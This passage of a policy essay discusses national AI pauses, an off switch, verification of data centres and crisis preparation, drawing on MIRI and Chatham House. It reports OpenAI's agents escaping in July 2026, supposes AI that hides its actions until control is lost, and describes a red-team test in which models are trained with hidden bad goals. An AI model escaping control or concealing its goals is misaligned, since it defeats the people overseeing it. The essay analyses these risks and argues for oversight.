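| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A country that repeals its halt and does nothing else returns to the Light-Touch scenario. Barnett and Scher do not expect that to last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armed forces, so a national project is likely to follow. By their ratings, moving to a national project reduces the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and dictatorship, and the risk of losing control of AI stays high. A government that adopted its halt for fear of losing control would not reduce that risk by taking over development.

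A country that keeps its halt and tries to frighten its rival into stopping moves towards the Threat of Sabotage scenario. This depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but exposed enough for foreign governments to watch and damage them. The victim also learns from each attack which weakness to fix, so sabotage may stop working after a few rounds.

The ratings are MIRI's judgements, and someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would rate Light-Touch and the national project much lower. The low ratings for Off Switch and Halt assume that other countries take part, so they may not hold for a government whose talks have failed. That government can still build its own part of the off switch. Barnett and Scher think people who disagree about the danger could support this, because building the switch does not commit anyone to using it.

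### A domestic pause as leverage

MIRI argues that pausing at home first might help restart the talks. Barnett and Scher suggest the United States could halt alone and use its lead to negotiate a wider halt. The pause would provide more time, and its expense would be good evidence that Washington took the danger seriously.

They support a domestic halt only if the US lead is large enough to last through the negotiations. If the lead is small or gone, China must pause at the same time. Either way, they do not expect a domestic halt to be stable for long. MIRI also requires that rivals' technology not yet be a threat. The law would also have to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, or the companies could continue the work abroad.

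A lead of about six months barely meets these conditions, if at all. The leverage is greatest on the first day of the pause and declines as the rival catches up, so a government should have a treaty text and a negotiating team ready before then.

Whether a pause helps also depends on why the talks failed. If China doubted that the United States would ever stop, a pause would address that doubt. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute Chatham House, blames other obstacles. It says that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. An American pause would show that the American objection had weakened, but it would not resolve China's objection to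 inspections. For that, negotiators need ways to check a data centre without seeing the models inside it.

### Preparing to pace the frontier

In July 2026, a broader group adopted much of MIRI's argument for building the means to stop before deciding whether to use them, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Dean Ball, who had questioned pause supporters in March and had since joined OpenAI, also signed and said that having no plan would be negligent.

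The case for preparing early is that leaders may have very little time once they become alarmed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and about 15 advisers had 13 days. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. A president who suddenly feared superintelligence would be in a position more like Kennedy's and would have to use whatever tools already existed.

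The first agreement would probably be crude. The United States and China might restrict their largest data centres for three months, check each other with satellites, spies, export records and a few inspectors, and use the time to design something better. Satellites can show that a site is giving off heat, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, so a rule that required some sites to shut down completely would be the easiest to check. If this is right, governments should work first on verification methods they could use within weeks. More elaborate ones, such as secure monitoring hardware built into chips, could wait until a first deal had provided the time and money to develop them.

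Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about treaties in general. They think binding rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is obvious, and that the chance will be brief because attention soon fades. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, with a fixed core and optional parts to suit the crisis. For example, a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

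After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond by that September, but they did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. An AI disaster might similarly lead to an agreement on warnings within months and to limits on development only much later.

Wilkinson and colleagues looked at the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, harms all the major powers alike, falls in a field with trusted experts, and already has institutions to deal with it. COVID-19 was a global emergency but met few of these conditions, and governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

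The escape of OpenAI's agents in July met some of these conditions. Nobody seriously disputed what had happened, and the escape alarmed Sam Altman enough to pause OpenAI's training. But the damage fell mainly on American companies, and no international body had the job of responding. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel two months later, but not on any limits.

### Why waiting for a crisis may be too late

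MIRI objects that nobody can count on a warning. The first serious accident might already be beyond control, especially if the AI could hide what it was doing until then. Barnett and Scher add that people interpret the same evidence differently, so an incident may not persuade every leader. A government may also fix the particular fault without addressing the general problem.

A crisis can also push governments in the wrong direction. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, many Americans would want to beat China even more. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and they don't recommend waiting for a crisis without preparing.

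Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks preparation can be too timid. In comments that thezvi reprints, Soares calls the employees' statement "softpedaling". Soares argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance of collapse or one above 90%, the authorities would close it at once rather than plan to close it later. The comparison is fair for someone with Soares's view of the odds, but a city can close its own bridge without a rival's agreement, and the statement asks for the tools that a joint halt would need. The objection is strongest against a government that keeps preparing and never decides what would make it act. A government could avoid this by publishing in advance which events would trigger a pause, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control.

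### Preparations that are useful either way

Scher and colleagues include an appendix of steps that governments could take now, most of which do not depend on talks succeeding. The table shows how much of each main step a country could complete alone.

| Step | What a country can do alone | What needs another country |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Register its own; trace exports | Inspecting sites abroad |
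| Research on verification | Develop and test methods at home | Trials that both sides trust |
| Hotlines | Appoint staff; draft rules for using them | The line itself |
| Access to company information | All of it | Nothing |
| Incident plans | Shutdown orders and drills | Stopping an AI system that crosses borders |

Locating chips should come first, because almost everything else depends on it. Governments could collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, then compare them with what data centre owners declare. Large sites are hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 10,000 of them needs at least seven megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Smuggled chips are harder to find, and outsiders have only a rough idea of how many there are. Scher and colleagues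 estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China.

Research on verification could reduce China's objection to inspections. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running an existing one does, so inspectors might only need to confirm that a site has slow cables, without looking at its software. Scher and colleagues warn that it is much harder to check that an existing model is not helping with banned research, and that such checks will become more important as models improve. The research is therefore more urgent if the talks have failed, because development will probably continue.

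The United States and China already have an incident channel that could become a hotline. Each could decide on its own who answers it and which incidents it would report, then offer those rules to the other. This small step needs no agreement on limits and could continue while other talks are suspended.

A government can get information from AI companies without help from other countries. These companies know far more than governments about what their models can do, and a government that learns of a dangerous advance from the news has lost time it may need. Scher and colleagues want companies to brief key officials confidentially on important advances. They also want a single government team to assess models and plan for the next milestones before anyone reaches them.

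An incident plan should specify who can order a shutdown, under what law, and how to carry it out if the usual method fails. Barnett and Scher ask whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, and the government should know the answer before it needs to order a halt. The WannaCry ransomware attack shows the harm that poor preparation can do. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many British hospitals had not installed it. Some shut down their own systems during the attack because central advice had not reached them in time.

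Many of these preparations would also help a country to race. Barnett and Scher note that export controls and better protection for models serve a national project as well as an off switch, so a rival could reasonably wonder which one a government was pursuing. A government can make its purpose clearer by sharing its verification research and inviting foreign experts to test it, which a country planning a secret race would be less likely to do.

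### Spending three months of a six-month lead

Suppose a country with a six-month lead stops training more capable models for three months and puts the effort into safety. If its rival moves at the leader's former pace, the lead shrinks to three months. If the rival moves half as fast, the lead shrinks to four and a half months. If the rival moves twice as fast, perhaps because its own models have begun to speed up research, the lead is gone by the end of the pause.

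The extra time is much more useful if the country also moves researchers into safety work. A company with 100 safety researchers can do 300 researcher-months of work in the three months before its next model. If it also reassigns 500 other researchers, each a third as productive at safety work, the total rises to 800, which would take the original team eight months. But the newcomers will waste much of their time unless somebody has already listed experiments for them to run. Barnett and Scher recommend preparing such lists in advance, partly so that AI systems can do some of the research.

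Extra time may also be more useful now. A commentator quoted by thezvi thinks that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 (2019) would have changed nothing, but that six more months could now be decisive because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster. That holds only if the researchers can trust the agents' work, which is part of what they are trying to establish.

In the earlier worked example, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe success is worth 0.3, and the leading country has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose that spending half the lead on research cuts this chance to 65%, and that the rival doesn't use the research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%, the three months are worthwhile if they bring the country's own risk below about 42%. If it starts at 90%, they only need to bring that risk below about 88%. If it starts at 10%, even eliminating the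 country's own risk would not make up for the smaller chance of winning. MIRI expects alignment to take years or decades. If that is right, the most useful result of three months of research would be clear evidence that nobody should continue.

The country needs two measures to decide when to end the pause. The first is its lead over rivals, which determines how much longer it can wait. Officials should check the lead monthly, because a rival moving at one and a half times the leader's former pace would cut a six-month lead to three months in two months. The second is whether the safety work has succeeded. One way to test this is to have one team secretly train models with hidden bad goals and see whether another team can detect them. The government should set the pass mark before the pause begins, when nobody yet knows which result would suit them.

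If the tests succeed, the company can train one slightly larger model and repeat them. If the tests fail, the shrinking lead is not a reason to resume, because it is not evidence that the next model would be safe. The government should instead extend the pause and show the rival the results while it still has a three-month lead to bargain with.
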